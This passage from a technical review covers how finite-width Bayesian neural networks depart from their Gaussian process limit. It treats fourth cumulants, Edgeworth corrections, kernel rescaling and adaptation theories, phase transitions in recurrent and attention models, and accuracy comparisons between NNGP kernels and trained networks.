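Like the kernel, U depends on the architecture and the prior variances but not on the targets.

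Deeper networks depart further from the infinite-width limit. With ℓ hidden ReLU layers of width N and a single input, the fourth cumulant is exactly 3[(1 + 5/N)^ℓ − 1], which follows from a known formula that *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) restates. At width 100 this is 0.15 for one hidden layer and 1.89 for ten. A deep network therefore has to be much wider than a shallow one to be as close to its Gaussian process.

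### The Edgeworth expansion

An Edgeworth expansion turns cumulants into a corrected density. It multiplies the Gaussian density by a series of polynomials, with coefficients that the higher cumulants determine. For the ReLU network at one input, with g(f) as the standard Gaussian density, the expansion to order 1/N is

p(f) ≈ g(f) [1 + (5/8N)(f⁴ − 6f² + 3)].

The coefficient 5/(8N) is the fourth cumulant, 15/N, divided by 4!. At width 20, the correction raises the density by 9% at f = 0, lowers it by 16% at f = 2 and nearly doubles it at f = 3. Outputs close to zero or far from it become more common, and those in between become less common. At widths of 3 or less, the formula gives negative values near f = ±1.7, so it is no longer a probability density.

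Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, proves how accurate such expansions are for fully connected networks of fixed depth. With enough terms, the total variation distance between the expansion and the network's true output distribution shrinks as 1/N^m for any chosen m. If the likelihood is bounded and continuous, the posterior computed from the expansion converges to the network's true posterior at the same rate. As with the earlier convergence rates, the constants in these bounds depend on the inputs, so the bounds don't show how wide a network must be for a given data set.

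### The corrected average

Naveh and colleagues put the corrected prior into Bayes' rule and kept the terms of order 1/N. Write G for the matrix (K + σ²I)⁻¹, r for Gy, and c for Gk₀. Their result for the posterior mean is

f̄(x₀) ≈ k₀ · Gy + (1/6N) Σᵢⱼₖ Ũᵢⱼₖ (rᵢrⱼrₖ − 3Gᵢⱼrₖ),

where the sum runs over all triples of training examples and

Ũᵢⱼₖ = U(x₀, xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) − Σₗ cₗ U(xₗ, xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ).

With the last three inputs fixed, U is a function of its first input alone. Ũ is the error that Gaussian process regression makes at x₀ when it predicts this function from its values at the training inputs. Each entry rᵢ of the list r is the Gaussian process's misfit on example i, yᵢ − f̄(xᵢ), divided by σ².

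The Gᵢⱼrₖ term is linear in the targets, so it has the same effect as a small change to the kernel. The rᵢrⱼrₖ term is cubic, so doubling every target multiplies it by eight. Gaussian process regression is linear in the targets, so its predictions contain no such term.

A single training example shows where both terms come from. Take the ReLU network with kernel value 1, and predict at the training input itself. Writing S = 1 + σ² for the variance that the Gaussian process assigns to the target, the formula becomes

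f̄ ≈ y/S + (5/2N)(σ²y/S³)(y²/S − 3).

For y = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the prediction is 0.8 − 0.70/N. The linear term has the same effect as lowering the kernel value from 1 to 1 − 6/N, and the cubic term has the same effect as raising it by 1.6y²/N. For y = 3 and the same σ², the cubic term is larger and the prediction is 2.4 + 4.0/N.

The finite network behaves this way because its prior is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances A. A target far from zero is more probable under a large A, so the data shift the mixture towards large values. Under a larger A, the function accounts for more of the target and noise for less, which moves the prediction towards the target. A target near zero has the opposite effect. This reweighting contributes y²/S − 1 to the last bracket. The remaining −2 comes from averaging over A, because the fraction of the target that the prediction retains, A/(A + σ²),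 rises less steeply as A grows. An infinitely wide network has only one A, so there is nothing to reweight.

The posterior variance also changes. In a Gaussian process it depends on the inputs but not the targets, whereas Naveh and colleagues' correction to it is quadratic in the targets. In the one-example case, the variance rises if y² is larger than S and falls if it is smaller, so a surprising target leaves the finite network less certain than its Gaussian process.

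These changes can be very small. In the earlier hand calculation, with two training examples and a test input at 30°, the formula gives 0.348 − 0.25/N, so at width 1,000 the shift is 0.00025. Given the scatter of 0.41 found there, reducing the standard error to the size of that shift would take about 2.8 million independent snapshots, so for practical purposes a network of width 1,000 can be treated as infinite in that problem.

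### Why the correction rises and then falls with more data

The correction need not keep growing with the data set, even though the sum over triples has n³ terms. With no data it is zero, because the average output is then zero at any width. Naveh and colleagues evaluated the formula for a quadratic target on a sphere and found that the correction at first grows in proportion to n, then peaks and falls as 1/n.

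The fall follows from how r and Ũ change with the number of examples, n. When n is large, averages over the input distribution can replace sums over the training set. If the target is made up of functions that the kernel can represent, the Gaussian process's misfit shrinks as σ²/n, so each rᵢ shrinks as 1/n. Summing over n examples cancels that factor, so the cubic term's sum stays the same size. For the linear term, Naveh and colleagues have only numerical evidence of the same cancellation. Ũ is a regression error, and it keeps shrinking as the examples fill the input space.

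The one-example formula shows the same rise and fall. Suppose n noisy measurements at the same input have noise variance 4 and happen to average exactly 1. They are equivalent to a single target of 1 with noise variance 4/n:

| Measurements n | Gaussian process prediction | Correction multiplied by N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.22 |
| 7 | 0.636 | −0.87 |
| 100 | 0.962 | −0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | −0.02 |

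The correction is largest when the data have moved the prediction well away from the prior but haven't yet determined it. With much more data, the correction and the Gaussian process's own error both fall as 1/n, so the correction becomes small in absolute terms but not relative to that error. In the table, their ratio settles at 5/N.

This result covers only the first correction. The higher-order terms can also grow with the number of examples, and the expansion can break down when n is comparable to N. The next section covers that case.

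### Two-layer networks on a sphere

Naveh and colleagues tested the formula on networks with one hidden layer, using both quadratic units, φ(h) = h², and ReLU units. The inputs were random points on a sphere in 16 dimensions, and the target was xᵀAx, where A was a matrix with random Gaussian entries. They used 110 training examples and a noise variance σ² of 0.2.

A quadratic target in 16 dimensions has 136 free coefficients, so 110 examples cannot determine it. Naveh and colleagues chose this setup on purpose, since networks that had learned the target completely would have matched the Gaussian process just because both matched the target. The average network output at a test point was far from the true value but close to the Gaussian process prediction.

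They then measured the mean squared gap between the averaged networks and the Gaussian process at different widths. A correction of order 1/N should make the squared gap fall as 1/N², and it did for both kinds of unit from a width of about 500. For quadratic units, adding the correction cut the squared gap more than tenfold, so the typical error in predicting a network's average output fell by a factor of more than three. The test is demanding because the correction has no adjustable parameters.

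Below a width of about 100, the corrected formula was less accurate than the plain Gaussian process, because it keeps only the 1/N correction and the terms of order 1/N² and beyond are no longer small. That width is close to the number of training examples, n = 110, but the experiment used only one data set size, so we can't tell from it whether the threshold depends on N alone or on n/N.

Quadratic units suit the test because U is then an exact polynomial in the inner products of the inputs. For ReLU units, Naveh and colleagues have only an infinite series for U, which converges when the four inputs are nearly unrelated and diverges when some of them coincide. Inputs coincide in many terms of the sum, but Naveh and colleagues suggest leaving those terms out for large data sets, where they are a small minority.

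With a step size of 0.003, training became unstable at widths of 1,000 and more, in line with the rule that the largest stable step size halves when the width doubles. Step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0005 gave almost the same gaps between the networks and the Gaussian process, so the finite step size did not cause those gaps.

### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

The same authors trained a network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones on CIFAR-10 images, again with full gradients, weight decay and added noise. The network had no pooling, so its last layers received the features from each image position separately.

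With only ten training images, the squared gap to the Gaussian process fell as 1/N², where N is the number of channels, as in the two-layer test. Because the gap itself shrinks as 1/N, the number of independent samples has to grow as N² to keep the random error below it. Naveh and colleagues averaged over four starting points for networks of up to 80 channels and over 10 to 16 for wider ones, then subtracted an estimate of the remaining scatter.

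With 1,000 training images, the networks also approached their Gaussian process. At the largest channel numbers, the squared gap fell with an exponent of −1.77, close to but not yet at the −2 expected when the first correction dominates. The match was best at 112 channels, where the mean squared difference was about 0.007.

Some of the finite networks had a lower test error than the Gaussian process they were approaching, and with 1,000 images the error rose as channels were added. Naveh and colleagues had expected the error to fall and then rise past some best width. The advantage comes from width alone, since the noise, weight decay and training method were the same throughout. Other researchers found a larger gap for ordinarily trained networks, but those networks also benefit from large steps and early stopping.

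### What the infinite limit does to shared weights

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, while a locally connected layer has a separate filter for each position. Sharing the filters should help with images, because an edge looks the same wherever it appears. Without pooling, though, the two architectures have the same Gaussian process. Earlier researchers had found that locally connected networks trained in the ordinary way did about as well as their Gaussian process, while convolutional networks did much better.

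Without pooling, the output layer has independent weights for each position, so the kernel compares only matching positions in two images. The kernel is therefore the same whether or not the filters are shared across positions.

The fourth cumulant does involve different positions, because two of its four output weights can belong to one position and the other two to another position in the same channel. The average over the two positions splits into a product if they have separate filters, but if they share a filter it doesn't, and an extra contribution of order 1/N remains, where N is the number of channels.

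For example, consider a ReLU network with one convolutional layer and output variance 1, applied to an image made of two identical patches. If the patches share filters, the fourth cumulant of the output is 15/N. If each patch has its own filters, it is 7.5/N, because the output averages over twice as many independent units. The two networks have the same kernel, but their priors differ at any finite N and converge as N goes to infinity.

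Naveh and colleagues show that the leading correction can distinguish convolutional networks from locally connected ones. They didn't train locally connected networks for comparison, so the claim that the correction favours convolutional networks on real images is an inference from common practice.

Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, give a more concrete account for one convolutional layer. They let the number of channels and the number of examples grow together, which goes beyond a 1/N correction. Let Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) be the kernel between patch i of one image and patch j of another. The network then predicts as a Gaussian process would with the kernel

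K(x, x′) ∝ Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ(x, x′),

where the matrix Q depends on the training data, including the targets. As the number of channels becomes much larger than the number of examples, Q becomes the identity matrix and only the terms with i = j survive. A shape that appears in the top left of one image and the bottom right of another then contributes nothing to their similarity. With fewer channels, Q can have entries off the diagonal, so the data can make such matches count.

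A fully connected network with one hidden layer has no such freedom. Aiudi and colleagues find that, in the same limit, its whole kernel is multiplied by a single number. Changing the prior variance of the output weights in an infinitely wide network has the same effect, so the finite network can't beat a well-tuned infinite one. Locally connected networks also lack the convolutional mechanism. The derivation relies on an informally justified Gaussian approximation and on posterior sampling, and Aiudi and colleagues caution that ordinary optimisers may activate other forms of feature learning.

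### Narrow networks with several branches

Even without convolutions, a finite network whose kernel is a sum of parts can adjust the contribution of each part. *When Narrower Is Better* (Zhang and Sompolinsky, 2024) studies networks that add up the outputs of several independent branches, each with its own kernel, as a simple model of residual networks. In the infinite limit, all branches get the same weight in the total kernel. At finite width, a branch's weight is the average squared size of its output weights under the posterior, which depends on the data.

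To test this, they generated targets from a teacher network with two branches of different strengths. They then sampled the posterior of a student network with the same architecture using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the weights momentum. The units were linear and the data came from a synthetic graph. At width 4, the strengths of the student's two branches closely matched the teacher's. At width 1,024, the student's branches were indistinguishable from each other, as in the Gaussian process limit.

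The error of the average prediction grew with width. When the prior variance was small, the variance of a single network's prediction fell with width, so the best width depended on the balance between the two. The error of the average prediction also grew with width on Cora, a benchmark of scientific papers linked by citations. Linear branches are far simpler than practical networks, but the experiment shows that a Gaussian process limit can predict worse than a network 250 times narrower than one that approximates the limit well.

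### Tests at moderate width

In the most extensive recent test, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) sampled the posteriors of fully connected networks with 200 units per layer and up to about ten hidden layers. The tasks were to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and to learn a linear function of random inputs. For each setting they ran Langevin dynamics at T = 0.1 with a step of 0.001 and collected on the order of ten million samples. As a check, they also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which has no error from finite steps.

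The infinite-width formula became less accurate as the networks got deeper, and it often predicted the wrong trend. With more training examples relative to the width, it was inaccurate even for shallow networks. In ReLU networks on random inputs, the measured error started on one side of the infinite-width prediction and crossed to the other at around three hidden layers. The first-order correction is proportional to nℓ/N for n training examples, ℓ layers and width N. It has the same sign at every depth, so it can't produce this crossing. At 200 units and a few hundred examples, neither the Gaussian process formula nor its first-order correction describes these networks accurately.

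*Beyond NNGP* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which ReLU networks of width 128 learned a step function. The posterior samples clustered much more tightly than the Gaussian process formula predicts. However, the experiment also sharpened the likelihood in proportion to the width, which amounts to assuming far less noise in the targets. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of width and a lower temperature, so it gives no estimate of the finite-width correction at fixed T.

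## When does the network learn features that no fixed Gaussian process has?

The equality between noisy training and Gaussian process regression depends on two claims that can fail separately. The first is that Langevin training samples the Bayesian posterior, which holds at any width and for any amount of data. The second is that this posterior comes from a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, which requires the width N to be large enough for the data. Helias and colleagues point out that in this limit the formula is the same as for Bayesian linear regression on fixed random features, so only the readout weights learn. Outside this limit, the hidden layers also respond to the targets, which is called feature learning.

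### The price of a large output

Take a network with one hidden layer of N = 100 linear units and one input, with weights scaled so that the output f has prior variance 1. A Gaussian process gives f = 14.1 (which is √(2N)) a density of order e⁻¹⁰⁰. The network can produce this output more cheaply. Given the hidden weights, f is Gaussian with variance κ, the average squared activity of the hidden units. The prior probability of a given κ is about

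exp(−(N/2)(κ − 1 − ln κ)).

Doubling κ from 1 to 2 multiplies the probability by e⁻¹⁵, and requiring an output of 14.1 then multiplies it by e⁻⁵⁰, for a total of e⁻⁶⁵. No other κ gives a larger total. Nearly all of the very rare random networks with this output therefore have hidden units about twice as active as usual. When the target is 14.1 and there is little noise, these networks dominate the posterior.

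Large deviations theory calculates the rates at which such exponentially small probabilities decay. *Beyond NNGP* applies it to deep networks whose outputs are of order √N. The decay rate for a set of outputs is the minimum, over all kernels, of the rate for those outputs under a Gaussian process with that kernel plus the rate for the kernel itself. Conditioning on data adds a term for the misfit between the outputs and the targets. The paper proves that, unless every target is zero, the most probable kernel differs from the NNGP kernel however wide the network is.

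The size of the difference depends on the problem. The paper's step-function test at width 128 mixed the effects of width and a sharpened likelihood, but they can be roughly separated. At a new input, the rescaled output had mean 1.94 and standard deviation 0.187, against 1.88 and 1.98 under the ordinary Gaussian process scaling. A fixed Gaussian process with the same sharpened likelihood would have the same mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.98/√128 ≈ 0.175. The change of kernel therefore raises the mean by about 3% and the standard deviation by about 7%, and the lower noise accounts for the rest of the difference in standard deviation.

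### Three ways to leave the limit

For several training points, Helias and colleagues write the posterior log-probability of the hidden layer's kernel matrix C, up to a constant, as

−N·I(C) − ½ yᵀ(C + TI)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(C + TI),

where I(C) is the cost per unit of width, zero at the NNGP kernel K. The kernel moves away from K when the other two terms are as large as the first, which can happen in three ways.

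**Large datasets.** Both data terms grow with the number of examples n, so they remain comparable in size to the first term in the proportional regime, where n and N go to infinity at a fixed ratio n/N.

Mean-field scaling divides the output by a further √N and the temperature by N. Since (f/√N − y)²/(2T/N) = (f − √N y)²/(2T), this is equivalent to training a standard network on targets √N times larger. Even a single training example can then change the kernel of an arbitrarily wide network.

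**Very low noise.** A component of the targets along a direction in which K has eigenvalue λ contributes ½y²/(λ + T). For y = 1 and λ = 0.001, lowering T from 0.1 to 0.001 raises y²/(λ + T) from about 10 to 500. Low noise therefore matters most when the targets have components along directions in which K has small eigenvalues. Otherwise, lowering T changes little.

The 1/N correction often does not help here. Ringel and colleagues estimate that its cubic term grows as n²/N times the cube of the prediction error. This term stays small as n grows only if the squared error falls faster than n^(−4/3), which holds for the simple targets where the correction peaks and then fades. They cite measured exponents of about 1 in some settings and between 0.26 and 0.58 in others, all below 4/3, so adding data at fixed width eventually invalidates the expansion. In this regime, theorists have to solve for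 the new kernel directly.

### One number for the whole kernel

Li and Sompolinsky developed the simplest such theory in 2021 for deep linear networks, whose output is linear in the input but not in the weights. Helias and colleagues rederive the result in a way that shows what the new quantities mean.

Start with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ·x. If the readout weights aⱼ are held fixed, the outputs are exactly Gaussian, with a covariance proportional to ‖a‖². Let q be ‖a‖² divided by its prior average. The covariance is then qK, and the network's whole departure from a Gaussian process sits in the random number q. Under the prior, q is an average of N squared Gaussians, so its relative spread is only √(2/N), and its cost has the same form as that of κ above. Adding the log-probability of the targets under the kernel qK and setting the derivative to zero gives a self-consistency equation:

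q − 1 = (1/N) [ yᵀ(C + TI)⁻¹C(C + TI)⁻¹y − tr(C(C + TI)⁻¹) ], with C = qK.

The trace equals the average of the first term in the bracket when the targets are drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel C and noise T. So q stays at 1 if the targets are as large as the NNGP predicts, rises if they are larger and falls if they are smaller.

Without noise, and with K invertible, the equation becomes a quadratic. Let s = yᵀK⁻¹y/n, which averages 1 for targets drawn from the NNGP. Then

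q² − (1 − n/N) q − (n/N) s = 0.

| n/N | q for s = 4 | q for s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.27 |

With L hidden layers of equal width, each layer contributes a factor q, and the same equation holds with the kernel C = q^L K. The product of the factors measures the squared length of the readout vector after it is multiplied back through the layers above the first. Depth brings the kernel closer to the scale of the targets. For example, with n = N, no noise and s = 4, the kernel doubles with one hidden layer and triples with four. The derivation assumes that all layers share the same q. Helias and colleagues checked numerically, for four hidden layers, that this solution is the most probable one.

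Multiplying the kernel by q has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the noise variance by q:

f̄(x₀) = k₀ · (K + (T/q)I)⁻¹ y.

As T goes to zero, q drops out of the average output, which becomes the ordinary NNGP prediction even with as many examples as hidden units. The variance becomes q times the NNGP variance. Where this theory is right, the average still matches the NNGP prediction at low noise far outside the conditions originally required for that match, but the error of a single network changes.

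### Extending it to nonlinear networks

With a nonlinear activation φ, the outputs at fixed readout weights are no longer Gaussian. Pacelli and colleagues proposed in 2023 to treat them as Gaussian anyway, which leads to the same equation with the nonlinear NNGP kernel. Ringel and colleagues point out that this assumes the sum Σᵢ cᵢφ(v · xᵢ) is nearly Gaussian when v is random, and so nearly linear in v, for the coefficients cᵢ that dominate the calculation. The assumption is plausible if the sum runs over many weakly related terms. It fails when the targets are large, because the coefficients are then close to the network's remaining errors, which have a definite pattern. For example, if the inputs cover a sphere evenly and the errors form a cubic harmonic, the sum is a cubic function of v.

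Baglioni and colleagues extend the idea to deep nonlinear networks with the equivalent Wishart ansatz. In a linear network, each layer's kernel matrix C, given the layer below, is an average of N outer products of Gaussian vectors, so it has a Wishart distribution. The ratio of cᵀCc to its average then has the same distribution for every fixed vector c, so one random number per layer captures the fluctuations. The ansatz is to calculate as if this also held for nonlinear networks, which gives the kernel q₁q₂⋯q_L K.

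They first checked the ansatz on random networks by measuring how rare large fluctuations of the kernel are. For erf units, the measured rarity was close to the prediction. For ReLU units, it deviated more from the prediction, and large fluctuations were more common than predicted.

They then compared the ansatz with posterior samples from the networks of 200 units per layer for which the infinite-width formula had failed. The ansatz accounted for 95% to 99%, in the mean-square sense, of the gap between that formula and the measured training and test errors. It also reproduced the crossing at three hidden layers that no first-order correction can produce. On random inputs with n/N = 2.5, it became less accurate beyond three hidden layers, although for erf units the test error was off by at most 5% to 8%.

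The theory failed in a stranger way with ReLU units on car and plane images, at n/N = 2.5, T = 0.01 and six or more hidden layers. Training and test error settled on a plateau that agreed with the theory, then dropped abruptly. Four samplers gave the same result. The plateau could last millions of steps, the runs never returned to it, and the drop was sharper in larger networks at the same n/N. A Langevin run that stopped on the plateau would appear to confirm the theory even though it had not reached equilibrium.

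In a network with several outputs, a matrix replaces the number q. In a deep convolutional network, a matrix reweights pairs of paths through the image, so the average prediction can change even without noise. With 500 clothing images and 125 channels per layer, the theory reproduced much of the measured shift in the average output on individual test images, but it overestimated many of the shifts in a ten-class classifier.

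### A kernel that changes shape

Kernel adaptation keeps the whole matrix C instead of one number. In Helias and colleagues' version for one hidden layer, the most probable C is the NNGP average of φφᵀ, taken over a distorted distribution of hidden units. Let φ be the list of a unit's outputs on the training inputs, and let δ = (C + TI)⁻¹y, which is the average training error divided by T. The theory multiplies the prior probability of each unit by

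exp( (C_w/2N) [ (δ · φ)² − φᵀ(C + TI)⁻¹φ ] ),

where C_w/N is the prior variance of a readout weight. Units whose responses line up with the remaining errors become more common. This is feature learning in the everyday sense, and a single scale factor cannot express it. When N is much larger than n and the targets have ordinary size, the exponent vanishes and the NNGP kernel returns.

For linear units and large targets, the solution without noise is C = K + b yyᵀ, with b of order 1/N or smaller. With 1,000 nearly unrelated inputs, K is close to the identity matrix. If the targets are ±10 and the width N is 50,000, each entry of the kernel changes by about 0.001, but the changes add up along the direction of the targets, where the eigenvalue rises from 1 to 2.

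Kernel rescaling gives q ≈ 2 for the same problem, so it doubles the kernel in every direction. The two theories still predict the same average output, because (K + b yyᵀ)⁻¹y and (2K)⁻¹y both equal ½K⁻¹y. For linear units, this agreement holds at any temperature and at new inputs, as long as the targets are large enough to dominate the trace term. But rescaling doubles the noiseless variance, whereas using only the most probable C leaves it unchanged. The missing half comes from variation in the hidden kernel between draws from the posterior. Helias and colleagues warn that neglecting these fluctuations can cause sizable errors.

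### The dispute between the two

Baglioni and colleagues object that kernel adaptation hardly simplifies the problem. Each layer needs an n × n matrix and the equations for the layers are coupled, so when n is comparable to N, solving them is not fundamentally easier than sampling the N × N weight matrices. Earlier tests of such theories stopped at two to four hidden layers. Baglioni and colleagues also argue that comparing an adaptive theory only with the infinite-width formula is misleading, because one number per layer already closes most of the gap.

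Their most provocative evidence comes from mean-field scaling, where hidden layers change most. They sampled ReLU networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 car and plane images. At width 4,000, the last hidden layer had learned a kernel with clear blocks for the two classes. The theory's kernel was only a scaled copy of the NNGP kernel and had no such blocks, yet it predicted the test error well. Mean-field networks did better than standard ones almost entirely because their predictions varied less, while the errors of the average predictions were similar. The linear example above shows how both results can hold, since the hidden layer's kernel and the kernel that best describes the outputs are the same only in the NNGP limit.

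Others object that scaling a kernel cannot make it better suited to a task. At low noise, a rescaled kernel gives the same average prediction as the NNGP, so a theory that only rescales the kernel implies that feature learning cannot improve the average prediction of a fully connected network with one output. Bauer and colleagues argue that changes in the kernel's eigenvectors improve generalisation, and that uniform changes in its size do not. Helias and colleagues cite work in which an adapted kernel reduces the number of examples a network needs.

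The good fits on image tasks leave this question open, because a better-shaped kernel may help little when a fully connected network separates two classes on at most 1,000 images. Baglioni and colleagues acknowledge that the average predictions may differ on other tasks. Tasks where the NNGP average is wrong at every noise level would settle the question.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network, which is in effect a deep network whose layers share one weight matrix, is one example. Bauer and colleagues describe recurrent and deep networks with a single kernel theory under mean-field scaling. In this theory, the two differ only in that the deep network's independent weight matrices remove the correlations between layers.

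The first task has a target only at the last step. The theory predicts a threshold in the squared target divided by the product of the prior weight scales. Below it, the two architectures learn the same kernels, which already differ from the NNGP. Above it, the recurrent network's hidden states at different steps align, and its weight matrix develops an eigenvalue far outside the rest. Alignment helps because one strong direction in a shared matrix amplifies the signal at every step, a benefit that separate matrices don't provide.

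Physicists call this a second-order phase transition, a change that begins continuously at a sharp threshold. The overlap between hidden states is zero up to the threshold and then grows as the square root of the distance beyond it. In Langevin runs on linear networks of width 2,048, the overlap closely followed this predicted curve. The two architectures still make qualitatively similar predictions on this task, so the transition changes the representation more than the predictions.

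The answer is different in the second task, where the target is a sequence. The network receives one input at the start and has to produce a sine wave, with targets given at only some of the time steps. For odd activation functions, the NNGP kernel between different time steps is zero for both the deep and the recurrent network. Gaussian process regression therefore predicts 0 at every step without a target, and rescaling the kernel doesn't change this. The trained deep network also predicts 0 at those steps, but the trained recurrent network fills in the wave from a few targets.

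At second order in the strength of the targets, the recurrent network's kernel contains products that link one supervised step to another through the steps between them. These correlations carry the pattern to steps without targets. The deep network's kernel has no such products. Although the task has only one input pattern and linear units, no rescaled NNGP kernel could give the right average for it.

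### Learning to copy with attention

Attention layers combine information from different positions in a sequence, using weights that the network computes from the sequence. In the copying task in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, the parametrisation resembles mean-field scaling, so the attention pattern can respond to the targets.

Symmetry reduces the posterior over attention patterns to two numbers. One measures how much the layer attends equally to all positions, and the other how much it attends to the previous position. Their most probable values minimise an energy that combines a penalty from the prior with the misfit to the targets, and the shape of this energy changes with the number of training sequences n.

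With softmax attention, the energy has two minima, one for nearly uniform attention and one for copying. They are equally deep at about 300 sequences, and beyond that the copying minimum is deeper. The most probable attention pattern therefore jumps from one to the other in a first-order phase transition. With linear attention, the layer first ignores the context, and then uniform attention grows continuously from zero in a second-order transition. Copying takes over gradually at around 320 sequences. The theory predicts that uniform attention begins at about 23 sequences, whereas the paper reports about 100 in its experiments.

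The theory also predicts how the thresholds depend on the sequence length ℓ and the vocabulary size V. Softmax attention needs on the order of ℓ ln²ℓ sequences to learn to copy, and linear attention needs on the order of ℓ^(3/2)V^(1/2). In experiments over a range of lengths and vocabulary sizes, the loss changed close to the predicted boundaries, both in Langevin runs and in training with Adam. The Langevin runs departed from the theory near the gradual takeover, where the energy is flat and the pattern fluctuates widely. The derivation assumes a very wide layer and noise that is large compared with the squared error.

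The paper argues that a capability appears without warning at a first-order transition, but its theory compares equilibrium networks trained on different amounts of data. A jump between such networks doesn't imply a jump within a single training run, where the weights may take a long time to leave the old minimum or may approach the new one gradually.

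## Do Bayesian and infinitely wide networks predict as well as ordinarily trained ones?

Most experiments on the link between neural networks and Gaussian processes compare the test accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way, without injected noise, with that of Gaussian process regression or a sampled Bayesian neural network. They do not compare the functions these methods learn.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can still compute different functions. If each is right on 90% of test images and they fail on different images, they disagree on 20% of them. Classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 90% must disagree on at least 10% of the images. Such a gap refutes equality for the architecture, width, data set and training method tested, provided it is larger than chance allows. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. The regression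 formula gives an average over many networks, so a single network can do worse than the formula even where the equality holds exactly.

### Fully connected networks

Lee and colleagues, who extended the NNGP to deep networks, also ran an early large comparison. They trained fully connected networks on squared loss with the optimiser Adam and chose the depth, width and training settings on validation data. For the Gaussian process they chose the depth and the prior variances in the same way. With ReLU units, the test accuracies were:

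| Training images | Best network | Best NNGP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.1% | 55.7% |

The difference on the full MNIST set is 11 images out of 10,000, about one standard error. On CIFAR-10 the Gaussian process does clearly better. The two columns do not describe matching models, though. With 1,000 MNIST training images, for example, the best network had two hidden layers and the best Gaussian process had twenty.

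The trained networks also came closer to the NNGP's accuracy as they got wider. This is suggestive at most, because the theory doesn't imply that Adam without noise should lead to the NNGP. Lee and colleagues noted that this convergence would be guaranteed only if the training were fully Bayesian.

### Convolutions, large steps and weight decay

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran a far more systematic comparison on CIFAR-10. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, with or without pooling over image positions before the output. The baseline was mini-batch gradient descent with small steps and no weight decay. They then changed one ingredient at a time. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for networks in the parametrisation that divides each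 layer's output by √N:

| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, baseline | 46 | 61 | 81 |
| 64 baseline networks, averaged | 58 | 71 | 85 |
| One network with weight decay, large steps and early stopping | 55 | 77 | 82 |
| NTK regression | 58 | 67 | 77 |
| NNGP regression | 59 | 67 | 78 |

In the fully connected column, a single network is 12 points less accurate than either kernel, and averaging the predictions of networks trained from 64 random starts removes nearly all of the gap. This fits the theory of noise-free training, in which the average prediction over random starts is that of regression with the NTK. But the two kernels are within a point of each other, so accuracy can't show which one the average matches.

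Without pooling, averaged convolutional networks with 512 channels beat both kernels by about four points, so their average function differs from the kernels' predictions. Lee and colleagues also trained versions of these networks linearised around their starting weights. The average of the linearised networks reached only 65%, close to the kernels, which suggests that the advantage comes from the nonlinear part of training. With pooling, even a single network beats the kernels.

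Large steps are those above the threshold at which a wide network stops following its linear approximation. They added one or two percentage points of accuracy in the pooled and fully connected networks. Weight decay alone raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 46% to 54%. In the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay alone added less than a point, but with early stopping it raised accuracy from 61% to 76%. That network was also most accurate at an intermediate width rather than the largest.

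NTK theory doesn't cover networks trained with weight decay, and without injected noise this training doesn't lead to the NNGP predictions either. These accuracies are therefore evidence about ordinary training rather than Langevin training.

Data augmentation, which here means training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, increased the networks' advantage. With all the ingredients combined, the fully connected network reached 69% accuracy and the unpooled convolutional one 86%. The best NNGP results with augmentation were 62% and 73%. Full augmentation makes the data set too large for a single kernel regression, so Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of separate regressions on up to 50 augmented versions of the data.

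### Where infinite-width kernels stand

Better architectures have since made the kernels much more accurate. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, a paper from October 2024, reports 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for conventional infinite-width networks, against about 95% for standard residual networks, so the infinite-width networks' error rate is still nearly twice as high. Deep kernel machines also have no weights, but their kernels adapt to the training targets. They had already reached 92.7%, and the paper's method, which adds randomness to the kernels during training, reached 94.5%. Letting the kernel learn therefore nearly closes the remaining gap, but the kernel is then no longer the fixed NNGP.

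The NNGP can also be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence closely matches its accuracy. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) combined the NNGP prior with a softmax likelihood, sampled the posterior, and compared it with a trained finite network that had the same architecture and prior variances. For convolutional networks without pooling on CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the NNGP and 0.28 for the finite network. The NNGP was also more accurate, at 61% against 58%. Under heavy simulated fog, both were right on 29% of images, and the calibration gaps grew to 0.13 and 0.42. Tuning the finite network separately improved its accuracy but left its calibration about the same.

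### Bayesian networks against their own limit

A cleaner comparison uses Bayesian inference for both finite and infinite networks and varies only the width. Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width* for networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 200 units. For each setting, they drew 200 functions of one variable from known Gaussian processes and fitted each with finite networks and with the limiting NNGP.

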